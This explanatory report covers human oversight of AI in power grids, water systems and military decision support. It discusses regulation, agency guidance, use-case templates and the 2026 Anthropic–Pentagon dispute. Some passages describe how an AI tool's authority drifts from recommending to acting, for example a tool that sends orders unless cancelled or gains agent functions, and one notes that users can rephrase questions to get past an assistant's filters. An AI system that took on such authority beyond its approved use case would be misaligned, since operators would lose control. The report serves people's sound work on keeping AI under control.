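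The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the North American grid. They became mandatory in the United States after the 2003 blackout. Standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator, the company responsible for a part of the grid, to keep that part reliable through its own actions or by issuing "Operating Instructions". Power plants and local distributors must comply with these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. Another standard requires companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified system operators, whom NERC's glossary defines as individuals.

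The glossary also defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, and the definition excludes discussion of "potential options or alternatives". On a plain reading, a list of switching options from an AI system is therefore only advice until the control room operator adopts it, when it becomes a command. If the software sent an order straight to a power plant, the plant's operators could reasonably question whether they had to obey it. Yet grid companies have long used automatic generation control, which sends new output targets to power plants every few seconds without anyone approving each one. An AI model could replace the formula inside that loop without changing who formally holds authority.

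People also keep authority over key decisions in water and aviation. US federal guidelines call for certified operators to make the process decisions that affect public health in drinking-water plants. US aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over operating the aircraft, although the 2002 Überlingen collision showed that a controller and an automatic warning can give a crew conflicting instructions.

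All these rules name a responsible person, and several test that person's competence, but they contain much less about whether the person can judge a machine's recommendation. The grid operator with thirty seconds to decide and no network model would meet the certification standard just as well as one with ten minutes and a working model.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include safety components that help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. The list does not mention nuclear plants separately, so a reactor tool would presumably count as part of the electricity supply. AI in aircraft and trains can be high-risk under the part of the Act that covers regulated products.

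The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or non-safety performance optimisation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, the old definition risked covering more systems than the dangers justified, and the provider determines the intended purpose.

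This gives a supplier some influence over the legal status of its own product. The supplier of the grid software that recommends opening one breaker and closing another could market it as a way to prevent dangerous overloads or reduce congestion costs. The same code is more likely to count as high-risk under the first description than under the second. The test of what happens when the software fails limits this influence, but someone still has to decide whether a bad recommendation endangers people when an operator could reject it.

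The European Commission addressed such cases in draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version by early December. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that for a system to count as high-risk, the organisation using it must also be a "critical entity" designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same pressure-monitoring software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

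The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of which systems the draft treats as high-risk. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is also high-risk, as is a live translation tool that lets control-room staff talk to drivers. The translation tool takes no action, so the test is whether safety directly depends on the system, which can be true even if the system doesn't act by itself.

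The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. Anomaly-detection software is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it then merely enriches the operator's decision. A tool that warns the control centre of a likely outage, after which an operator can switch loads, is also not high-risk. The Commission reasons that such a tool does not act by itself and that a false warning does not cause an outage.

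That reasoning is weak on both counts. Automation bias can lead an operator to switch loads on a false warning, or to miss a real problem when no warning appears. The exemption also relies on the operator as the safeguard, yet it removes the duties on the tool that would help the operator fill that role. The Commission is reasonably concerned about burdening every forecasting program with a full compliance process, and other safety systems do back up many of these tools. But a control room that routinely acts on a tool's warnings depends on that tool more than the draft allows for.

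### What Article 14 requires, and from when

For systems that do count as high-risk, Article 14 sets out human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The supplier can build in the necessary measures, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

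- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 14's requirements are close to the information, competence and power to intervene that real authority needs. They do not include sufficient time, although a person with three seconds can hardly interpret anything. Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an infrastructure system with a human on the loop can comply. The article requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data.

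Pressing the stop button on an AI controller can leave a system without control. Traffic software can hand over to a fixed timetable, and a dosing program to manual settings. But a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so stopping its AI controller is safe only if another controller or an operator takes over immediately. The "safe state" therefore has to be a working fallback that someone keeps ready.

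The Act's duties for infrastructure systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, after technical standards and national assessment bodies fell behind schedule. Systems placed on the market or put into service before those dates come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private utility could install a high-risk tool in November 2027 and run it for years without the Act's oversight requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Control-room equipment often stays in service for a long time, so this exception could matter more than the delay.

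The European Union's AI Act excludes AI that suppliers sell or armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation is public or private. *Recital 24* justifies this by member states' responsibility for national security and by the role of public international law in defence. The word "exclusively" keeps a power company's use of a model within the Act even if an army uses the same model. The boundary is less clear for infrastructure protection, because a drone-detection system at a power station may serve both the company's safety and the state's security. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, expects that national security will be difficult to separate from public security.

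### The advice of the cyber agencies

The guidance of 3 December 2025 came from nine agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice with no penalties, but it applies to any AI an operator connects to its equipment, including many tools that the EU draft would not classify as high-risk.

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because some AI systems respond too slowly or irregularly for the strict timing of industrial control, and because trouble can escalate before operators notice it when AI directly influences equipment. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest adding points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the equipment's state. They say language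 models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because these models can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies also want a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, triggered by set performance thresholds. They advise operators to practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. This addresses the loss of skill that can leave a supervisor unable to take over. For passive tools, the agencies suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, so that a maintenance proposal from an AI tool receives the same scrutiny as one from an engineer.

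The agencies also advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 breakers, two of which are about to fail. If it catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, it will raise about twelve alerts, ten of them false. A supplier could still accurately describe the tool as 99% reliable on healthy equipment. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes.

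A risk assessment can easily overlook failures that the AI does not predict. In a fictional example from the guidance, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. The stated risk is that the company replaces equipment too early. The assessment omits the risk that the software misses a failure after staff have cut back their own inspections, although the agencies warn about this dependence elsewhere.

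The guidance represents the agreed judgement of security agencies. It gives no test results showing how much a human in the loop improves safety in a plant, which would require control-room experiments. The agencies note that international technical standards for AI were written largely with office IT in mind, and they leave open whether current methods for explaining a model's output are good enough for operational technology.

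### Matching oversight to consequences

A utility that accepts this advice still has to decide which functions need approval and which need only supervision. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes a scheme called "bounded autonomy". The paper focuses on robots and other AI with a physical body, but defines four modes of oversight for infrastructure generally.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
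|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety constraints and fallbacks in advance | Routine operation, and stabilisation too fast for people |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve an action before it happens | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery and large-scale failures |

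The modes can operate side by side. A grid might balance load automatically within milliseconds, keep an engineer on the loop for maintenance forecasts, and require approval before reconnecting a district after a storm. Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They argue mainly that AI trained on past data handles ordinary variation but may fail in a new kind of crisis, particularly when one failure sets off others across connected systems.

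Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme makes speed a separate criterion, which improves on a simple scale in which more risk always means more human involvement. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) comes closer to such a scale, assigning supervision to low-risk systems and active human involvement to medium- and high-risk ones. That would be hard to apply to a cascading power failure, which is about as serious as infrastructure risks get and can spread faster than any operator can respond. Sharma and Pursiainen allow full automation in such cases if engineers have assured its safety by design. This is effectively pre-authorisation, and protective relays have long worked on the same basis.

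Some of Sharma and Pursiainen's assignments are less convincing. They recommend human approval or command in transport emergencies, but a passenger in an automated car does not have the several minutes that a ship's officer may have to assess a collision course. Their scheme also gives people the largest role in a crisis, when, as they point out, stress and information overload make human judgement worse. They call for training and exercises to offset this. They do not specify who or what decides that a routine fault has become a crisis and switches the mode, which may be the hardest decision if the first signs are ambiguous.

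Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme is a conceptual argument based on the AI Act, technical documents from the international standards body ISO and earlier research on crises. They have not tested it with operators or on past incidents. The scheme is useful as a set of questions to ask about each function, but they have not yet shown that a plant organised this way would have fewer accidents.

### Whether supervision will replace approval

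Some practitioners expect the balance to shift from approval towards supervision as systems prove themselves. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) report this expectation in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, based on 18 interviews with senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The interviews were about generative AI in software engineering, and only two interviewees work in energy: a consultant on underwater vehicles and a design owner at a renewable energy provider. Bosch and colleagues quote the consultant, who builds such systems, on this shift. The consultant's opinion is informed, but it is weak evidence of what grid or plant operators expect. The researchers also chose interviewees for variety and did not aim for a representative sample.

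The consultant's experience also suggests that the move would be slow. One customer wanted an underwater vehicle that would complete its work at the press of a button, and the consultant saw this as a project to split into 250 parts that engineers could test. Bosch and colleagues hypothesise that organisations run into trouble when they give AI more authority than their testing, technical containment and oversight can support. They also expect heavy checking of a system with little authority to cause needless friction. If they are right, a utility should stop requiring approval for a function only after it has evidence about that function, so a good record in forecasting demand would not justify letting the same software switch lines.

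## How do supplier and customer define a use case so that people keep control?

A use case is a written statement of the task, users, setting and permitted actions for which a supplier provides a system. The rules in both sectors mostly do not specify how much time a person needs to make a decision or what evidence they must see. The supplier and customer can agree on these points before delivery. Otherwise, the software's default settings will determine them, and the people who chose those settings may never have seen the control room.

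### Which published methods bind anyone

Britain has the most detailed published method. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, directs the ministry's own staff and covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It applies to suppliers only indirectly, through the teams that buy from them. In October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), that AI from suppliers must meet the same standards as AI from within the ministry. The think tank CSIS still treats the directive as current in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026).

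JSP 936 is compulsory but allows some flexibility. The ministry's cover note calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the added risk. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and human-AI interaction.

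The American methods bind fewer people. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, issued Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. They cover planning, development and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021). Jared Dunnmon, then a technical director at the unit, told Federal News Network that the unit had aimed them at its own programmes. Eleven suppliers piloted them in 2022, according to the unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*.

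The Pentagon's central AI office followed in 2023 with a longer set of questions for AI projects, available online as Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) classed the toolkit as supplemental guidance in a survey of documents from November 2025. It is unclear whether project teams still use either method regularly. Neither binds a supplier unless the contract includes it.

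Lugo and Davis took an imaginary targeting tool through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found extensive guidance on human oversight, but no compulsory document or review that would apply it. A programme could therefore move into development without anyone checking that users would be able to override the tool. A conventional flight-planning program did not have this problem, because its users could check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. Only one analyst did the coding, and the programme was fictional, so the study provides evidence about the rules but little about how careful programme offices behave.

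AI suppliers' usage policies and internal reviews are company rules that apply to the customer only through a contract or licence. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how such limits can conflict with fast procurement and operational need. A general policy cannot name the officer or operator who is responsible for a particular decision, so the parties need to define a use case even when they agree on the policy.

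Gaube and colleagues published a template in March 2026 that is not specific to any sector, so power and water companies can use it. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Their trials suggest that it helps people think through who does what, but they did not test whether it prevents accidents. The template is a research proposal and has no legal force.

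### Naming the decision, the purpose and the permitted actions

The supplier and customer start a use case by naming the decision in words its owner would use, such as "whether to open this breaker" or "what identity to give this aircraft". "Network management" is too broad because it covers dozens of decisions that belong to different people. For each decision, they record which role has authority over it, who takes over at a shift change, and who may overrule it.

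Most published methods are weak on how to define a use case so that people keep control. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* has project teams identify the senior owners who are accountable for ethical, legal and safety risks, but those owners may be unavailable when an operator has to decide. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a "system card", a form that documents a system for both supplier and customer. The card covers law, supply chain, performance, security and ethics, so decision authority could easily get only one line under ethics.

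In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires a statement, for every agreed context of use, of where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable for using the system. The template from Gaube and colleagues also records how much discretion each user has and whether the overseer may halt the system. A trial of the template in hiring exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets.

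Next, the supplier and customer define the intended purpose and the excluded uses. The Pentagon toolkit recommends writing requirements in operational terms, with a complete set of the situations and conditions the users expect, and then translating them into functions and technical specifications. The first use case in the European Defence Agency's *AI Use Cases for Defence* shows how much work this takes. It supports decisions in a tactical scenario with several threats that move at different speeds, but its opening description also mentions strategic and operational decisions. A supplier would have to split that into single decisions before promising anything. The exclusions should name the related tasks that users will be tempted to try, such as using a grid tool to choose which customers lose power.

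In the third step, supplier and customer set down in writing whether the system may read, recommend or act for each function. The Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of how people and AI divide the functions in every mode and at every level of autonomy, partly to make sure that someone remains accountable for the effects. CSIS thinks British buyers also need shared terms for comparing products, including terms for how much authority users delegate to each one. The system's access rights should match the written limit. For example, a tool with a read-only connection to the grid control system cannot open a breaker, even if its developers change the interface.

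### Setting the bounds, the time and the evidence

Under JSP 936, a team must define the operating context and constrain the system's behaviour within it. The constraints may concern place, time or function. The team must also demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside those bounds, and monitor whether the real environment still matches the tested one. A use case should therefore include both a map and conditions that someone can check during a shift, such as the age of the data.

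The parties then work out how long the person has to decide. They start with the time until the action must take effect and subtract the time the software and equipment take. Suppose a power line will reach its limit in twelve minutes. If the tool takes one minute to calculate a plan and the switching takes three, the operator has eight minutes to decide.

An aircraft 30 km away, flying straight towards a defended site at 250 metres per second, arrives in 120 seconds. If the software needs 20 seconds of radar data to suggest an identity and an interceptor must launch 45 seconds before the aircraft arrives, the officer has 55 seconds to review the suggestion. If two such aircraft approach at once, the officer has about 27 seconds for each, and with four, less than 14. An average review time from a quiet exercise would not show this reduction.

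JSP 936 sets no minimum time for a decision. It recommends identifying sources of information other than the AI's advice, to show how much the AI may influence the operator. It also recommends that a relevant expert make additional checks on the output when AI supports important or risky decisions. Both are "should" requirements, but a use case can make them binding by listing what the person must see before deciding and which items come from outside the tool.

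### Setting the stop control and the test thresholds

Supplier and customer should put in writing who may use the stop control, how quickly it takes effect, what takes over, and how often staff practise working that way. The operator should not need permission to use it. The Ministry of Defence requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and wants training to include cases that force a return to older ways of working. However, JSP 936 does not specify a stop control for the operator. The Defense Innovation Unit's planning questions include how a team would roll a system back to an earlier version, but this may take hours and would not help an officer with 55 seconds.

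Test thresholds are the best-developed part of the published methods. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's guidance explicitly supported testing AI across its operating conditions, provided that a programme office knew to consult the supplementary documents. British teams must set performance targets for the operating context and show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI replaces an existing method, they must consider whether that method's targets are still acceptable. They must also involve users in testing, including after retraining. This matters because a tool can pass tests on its own and still make its users worse at the job.

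The number of tests limits how low an error rate a team can promise. If a tool makes no errors in 300 independent and representative cases, the testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 such cases without an error. Even a 0.1% error rate can be too high. In airspace with 1,000 airliners a day, a tool that mislabels 0.1% of them as hostile would do so about once a day.

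### How "assist with response" hands over the decision

Suppose the contract for the grid tool contains the line "The system will assist with response to network incidents." The first version summarises alarms. The second ranks switching plans, and the third selects the top plan for the operator to approve with a click. The fourth also prepares the switching orders, and the fifth sends them after sixty seconds unless the operator cancels. All five versions comply with the contract, even though the last changes the operator's role from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

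Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a military example in which each step seems reasonable. Analysts have a system identify and rank targets. One analyst picks a target and requests strike options, and the system matches aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the system produces a new option using only the aircraft already overhead, with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer still weigh that option, but by then the software has ranked the targets, estimated the harm and determined which options they see. A use case that allowed only the ranking of targets would have required a new decision before the system began to plan strikes.

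Supplier and customer can replace vague verbs such as "support", "manage" and "coordinate" with a permitted output, a recipient and a prohibition. For a power grid, the use case could read: "The system may show the transmission operator up to three switching plans. It may not select a plan, prepare an order or send one." To check the definition, they can imagine that the person does nothing after the output appears. If anything then happens to the equipment, the system has permission to act, whatever the contract calls it.

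### A switching adviser for a grid control room

The figures in this table and the next are illustrative. A real customer would derive them from its own network or airspace.

| Entry | What the parties write |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Whether to carry out a switching plan to relieve an overloaded line. The certified transmission operator on shift decides, and the shift supervisor may overrule. |
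| Purpose | Recommend plans for overloads expected within the next hour. |
| Excluded uses | Disconnecting customers, restarting after a blackout, instructing power plants. |
| Permitted actions | Read network data and recommend up to three plans. No ability to send commands. |
| Operating bounds | The network layouts in the test set, with measurements less than 30 seconds old. Otherwise the tool shows no plan. |
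| Time | Eight minutes for review. With less than three, the operator follows the existing emergency procedure. |
| Evidence | Loadings before and after each plan, from a separate network model, and the expected result of doing nothing. |
| Stop and fallback | A switch at the operator's desk removes the tool's advice at once. Staff work one shift a month without it. |
| Test threshold | In 3,000 varied past and simulated cases, no plan that overloads other equipment. |
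| Fresh approval | New network area, data source, user group or model version, or any ability to prepare or send orders. |

Because the tool is not allowed to prepare orders, the operator has to enter each step by hand, which takes time and could lead to opening the wrong breaker. A grid company might reasonably let the tool fill in the switching form while the operator confirms each step. It should approve that as a change to the permitted actions, with a new test of how often operators notice a wrong entry.

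The evidence is weak unless the network model is separate from the tool. If both use the same faulty record of which breakers are open, they will agree and both be wrong. The supplier and customer should therefore record which inputs the tool and the model share. Excluding power plants also prevents the tool from interfering with the nuclear operator's right to consent to changes that affect reactor power.

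### An identity adviser for an air-defence officer

| Entry | What the parties write |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | What identity to assign to an aircraft. The air-defence officer on watch decides. Whether to fire is a separate decision. |
| Purpose | Compare an aircraft's movements and signals with known patterns and suggest an identity. |
| Excluded uses | Ranking aircraft for attack, recommending weapons, identifying small drones. |
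| Permitted actions | Read sensor and flight-plan data and recommend an identity. No connection to the weapon controls. |
| Operating bounds | One named sector, listed aircraft types, two working sensors, and at most two unresolved aircraft per officer. |
| Time | 55 seconds for one aircraft. With less than 20, the officer follows the standing rules for unidentified aircraft. |
| Evidence | The main reasons for the suggestion, any conflicting data, and the aircraft's transponder signal and flight plan in a separate display. |
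| Stop and fallback | One switch hides all suggestions. The officer identifies aircraft manually and by radio, and practises this weekly. |
| Test threshold | No airliner labelled hostile in 3,000 test tracks, including detours around storms. Officers make fewer errors with the tool than without it. |
| Fresh approval | New sensor, sector, aircraft type, user group or model version, or any link to weapons. |

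Treating identification and firing as separate decisions prevents the common mistake of taking "hostile" to mean "shoot". The officer may have authority over both, but the decision to fire also depends on the rules of engagement and on what else is nearby.

A commander could challenge the time limit by arguing that the tool is most valuable in the last 20 seconds, when the officer has no other information. If tests showed that officers made better decisions with an unchecked label than under the standing rules, the commander would have a good case for changing the entry. The supplier and customer would then have to state in the use case that the officer is mostly following the software in those seconds, and the people who approved the change would share responsibility for the result.

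In Britain, the AI's ethical risk rating determines who must approve it. If the rating is minor or moderate, the part of the ministry that runs the project can approve it. A major rating goes to a defence-wide body, and a severe or critical one goes to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. This is a weakness for decision-support tools, because the main safeguard is often the officer using them. If a team overestimates how well the officer will catch errors, it may rate the risk too low and send the tool to too junior an approver.

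### How uses drift after delivery

New data feeds can change a system even if the model stays the same. Suppose an ally offers the air-defence unit data from another type of radar. The data adds coverage, but the model was trained on sensors with different errors and may mistake a gap in the new track for an evasive turn. JSP 936 recommends training data from sensors with the same characteristics as the final system's. When a team moves AI to a system with different inputs, it must analyse the difference and deal with its effects.

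New users change the conditions for human control. For example, the planning department might start using the grid tool, which was tested with certified operators, to schedule maintenance. The planners have more time than the operators but may not recognise an implausible plan. When the context of use changes, the British directive requires the team to re-examine how people exercise control and whether the lines of accountability are still clear. When AI passes to another part of the ministry, the receiving organisation's senior officer for responsible AI must also understand and accept the risk.

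Model updates are harder to judge from outside. An update can improve a model's average result but damage something the old version did well, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. British teams must therefore test both old and new behaviour after an update. American rules are vaguer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that Directive 3000.09 does not define which updates are "substantial" enough to require a weapon to be validated again. Lugo and Davis also found no set triggers for retraining or re-approval in the software pathway, and warn that teams may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update.

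Adding agent functions causes the largest change, because they can move the system from recommending to acting. A supplier may describe the ability to call other programs as a convenience feature in a routine release. In the grid tool, that ability could let software that used to only display a plan send it to a power plant. Such a feature should stay off until the owner of the decision and the original approver have agreed to a new use case.

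CSIS notes that a model that tested well can fail six months into operational use, even if the model itself hasn't changed, because its data or an adversary's behaviour has. JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate, which leaves the interval and the alarm level to each team. A use case can set both. For example, the grid company could suspend the tool if operators reject more than a fifth of its plans in a month. It should also look into any month with no rejections, since that may mean nobody is checking.

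No single review is enough to detect every change to a use case. A supplier's change notice, for example, covers a new model version but not a new group of users. The Pentagon toolkit recommends updating reviews when the field of application changes, at regular intervals, or both. To real-time and systemic oversight, Gaube and colleagues add compliance oversight, in which someone checks the system against regulations and contracts. A compliance officer would compare the written use case each month with the system's logs of who logged in, which data it read and which functions it ran. Operators are badly placed to do this because each small extension looks normal by the time they see it.

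The records must be good enough to support the review. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to link each release of a system to its exact data, model and settings. Without that link, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data, a tampered model or an ordinary software attack. The unit also may not know which earlier version is safe to restore. Lugo and Davis also cite a White House memorandum on federal AI purchases, which supports contract terms on rollback, agency-controlled test data, and standards that a new version must meet before deployment.

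Requiring full approval for every change would delay security patches and encourage staff to hide small changes. A more sensible division is to record cosmetic changes, repeat the tests after changes to the model or its data, and seek fresh approval when the decision, the users, the bounds or the permitted actions change, or when the repeated tests miss a threshold. The tables above are stricter, since they send every new model version for approval, which suits a tool's first year better than later years. This all depends on the supplier announcing updates in advance and letting the customer keep the old version while testing. According to CSIS, Britain's duties on monitoring and modification do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. Meanwhile, a procurement route that opened in April 2026 is meant to allow AI and other software to be bought within three months.

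### Can a general-purpose model have a listed use?

The uses of a language model that can summarise reports, write code and plan logistics are hard to list in advance. Some of its value comes from tasks nobody predicted, and a long approval process for each one would waste much of that value. British defence leaders take roughly this view in the Ministry of Defence's letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They want the most advanced models available as soon as possible at all levels of secrecy, and they urge staff to experiment. They also plan to explore ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

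The objection holds for the model but is less convincing for its deployment. A customer can install the same model twice, once to search personnel policies and once to advise on aircraft identity, with different data, users and access rights. British documentation already allows for this. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the ministry's AI centre that separates model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, from system cards, which cover the whole system and its environment. One model could have many system cards, each with its own named decision and owner. Testing needs the same detail, because an evaluator cannot judge whether a model is good enough for "any task" until someone specifies the task and how many errors are tolerable.

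Access rights leave a gap, because a tool with no connection to a radar or a weapon can still influence a decision. An officer who is unsure about an aircraft can type its speed, height and course into a general office assistant and ask whether it looks hostile. The assistant then influences the decision without having passed any of the tests in the table. Filters may block some such questions, but the officer can rephrase them. JSP 936 excludes common office tools from its scope if the risk from their output is low, and leaves users responsible for checking that output. Relying on users' checks works for drafting letters but not for assessing targets.

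A workable compromise is to let staff use general assistants for low-risk work, but allow only tools with their own approved use case for a short list of decisions, including firing weapons, identifying targets and switching high-voltage equipment. Some people will break this rule, particularly if the approved tool is slow or unpleasant to use, so the customer also has to make the approved tool easier to reach than a general assistant.

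## Can a supplier hold its customer to human control by contract?

A written use case protects decision authority only while both parties keep to it. A supplier can refuse to sell a model without limits on its use, but once the model runs on a classified military network, the supplier may be unable to tell whether the customer respects those limits. In 2026 a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, brought this problem into court. Two rulings followed, one for Anthropic and one against it. A separate lawsuit by a news site forced the release of more than 400 pages of contract papers.

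### From the 2025 agreements to "any lawful use"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for defence work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick targets and launch strikes without a person deciding. By January 2026 the policy permitted many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The defence department did not regard the two limits as a security risk at first, and it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

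In July 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That purpose covers everything from logistics to targeting. It suits a research programme but does not specify which decisions the tools may influence or who is responsible for each one.

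In the autumn the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed staff to put "any lawful use" into every departmental contract for buying AI services.

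Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows. Neither the law of armed conflict nor the department's own directive requires a person to approve each attack, so the customer decides how much human control most uses need.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

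### The ultimatum of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors, who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

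Amodei replied in public on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told everyone who does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

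OpenAI reportedly finalised an agreement for classified networks on the same day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The department quickly reached follow-up agreements with Google and xAI. An OpenAI spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

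OpenAI's stated limits overlap with those the department had just refused to accept from Anthropic. The public record does not show whether the agreement forbids anything that law and department policy do not already forbid. If it does not, it fits the "any lawful use" policy but could weaken whenever the department revises its directive. If it does, the department made an exception to that policy. In an internal memo that a news site published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon cut ties with his own company.

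OpenAI's limit on high-stakes automated decisions comes closest to protecting decision authority, but how much it protects depends on what counts as automated. An officer who approves a software-selected target in four seconds has formally made the decision, so the limit might not apply.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, who was also the department's negotiator. He wrote that Anthropic's terms gave it an operational veto, and that it could disable or alter the model during a military operation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

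### How the August and September rulings fit together

The courts could reach opposite results because Hegseth used two laws. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, one designation rests on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Congress reserved challenges under section 4713 for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other claims before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

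| | Ruling of 27 August | Ruling of 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
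| Fair process | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

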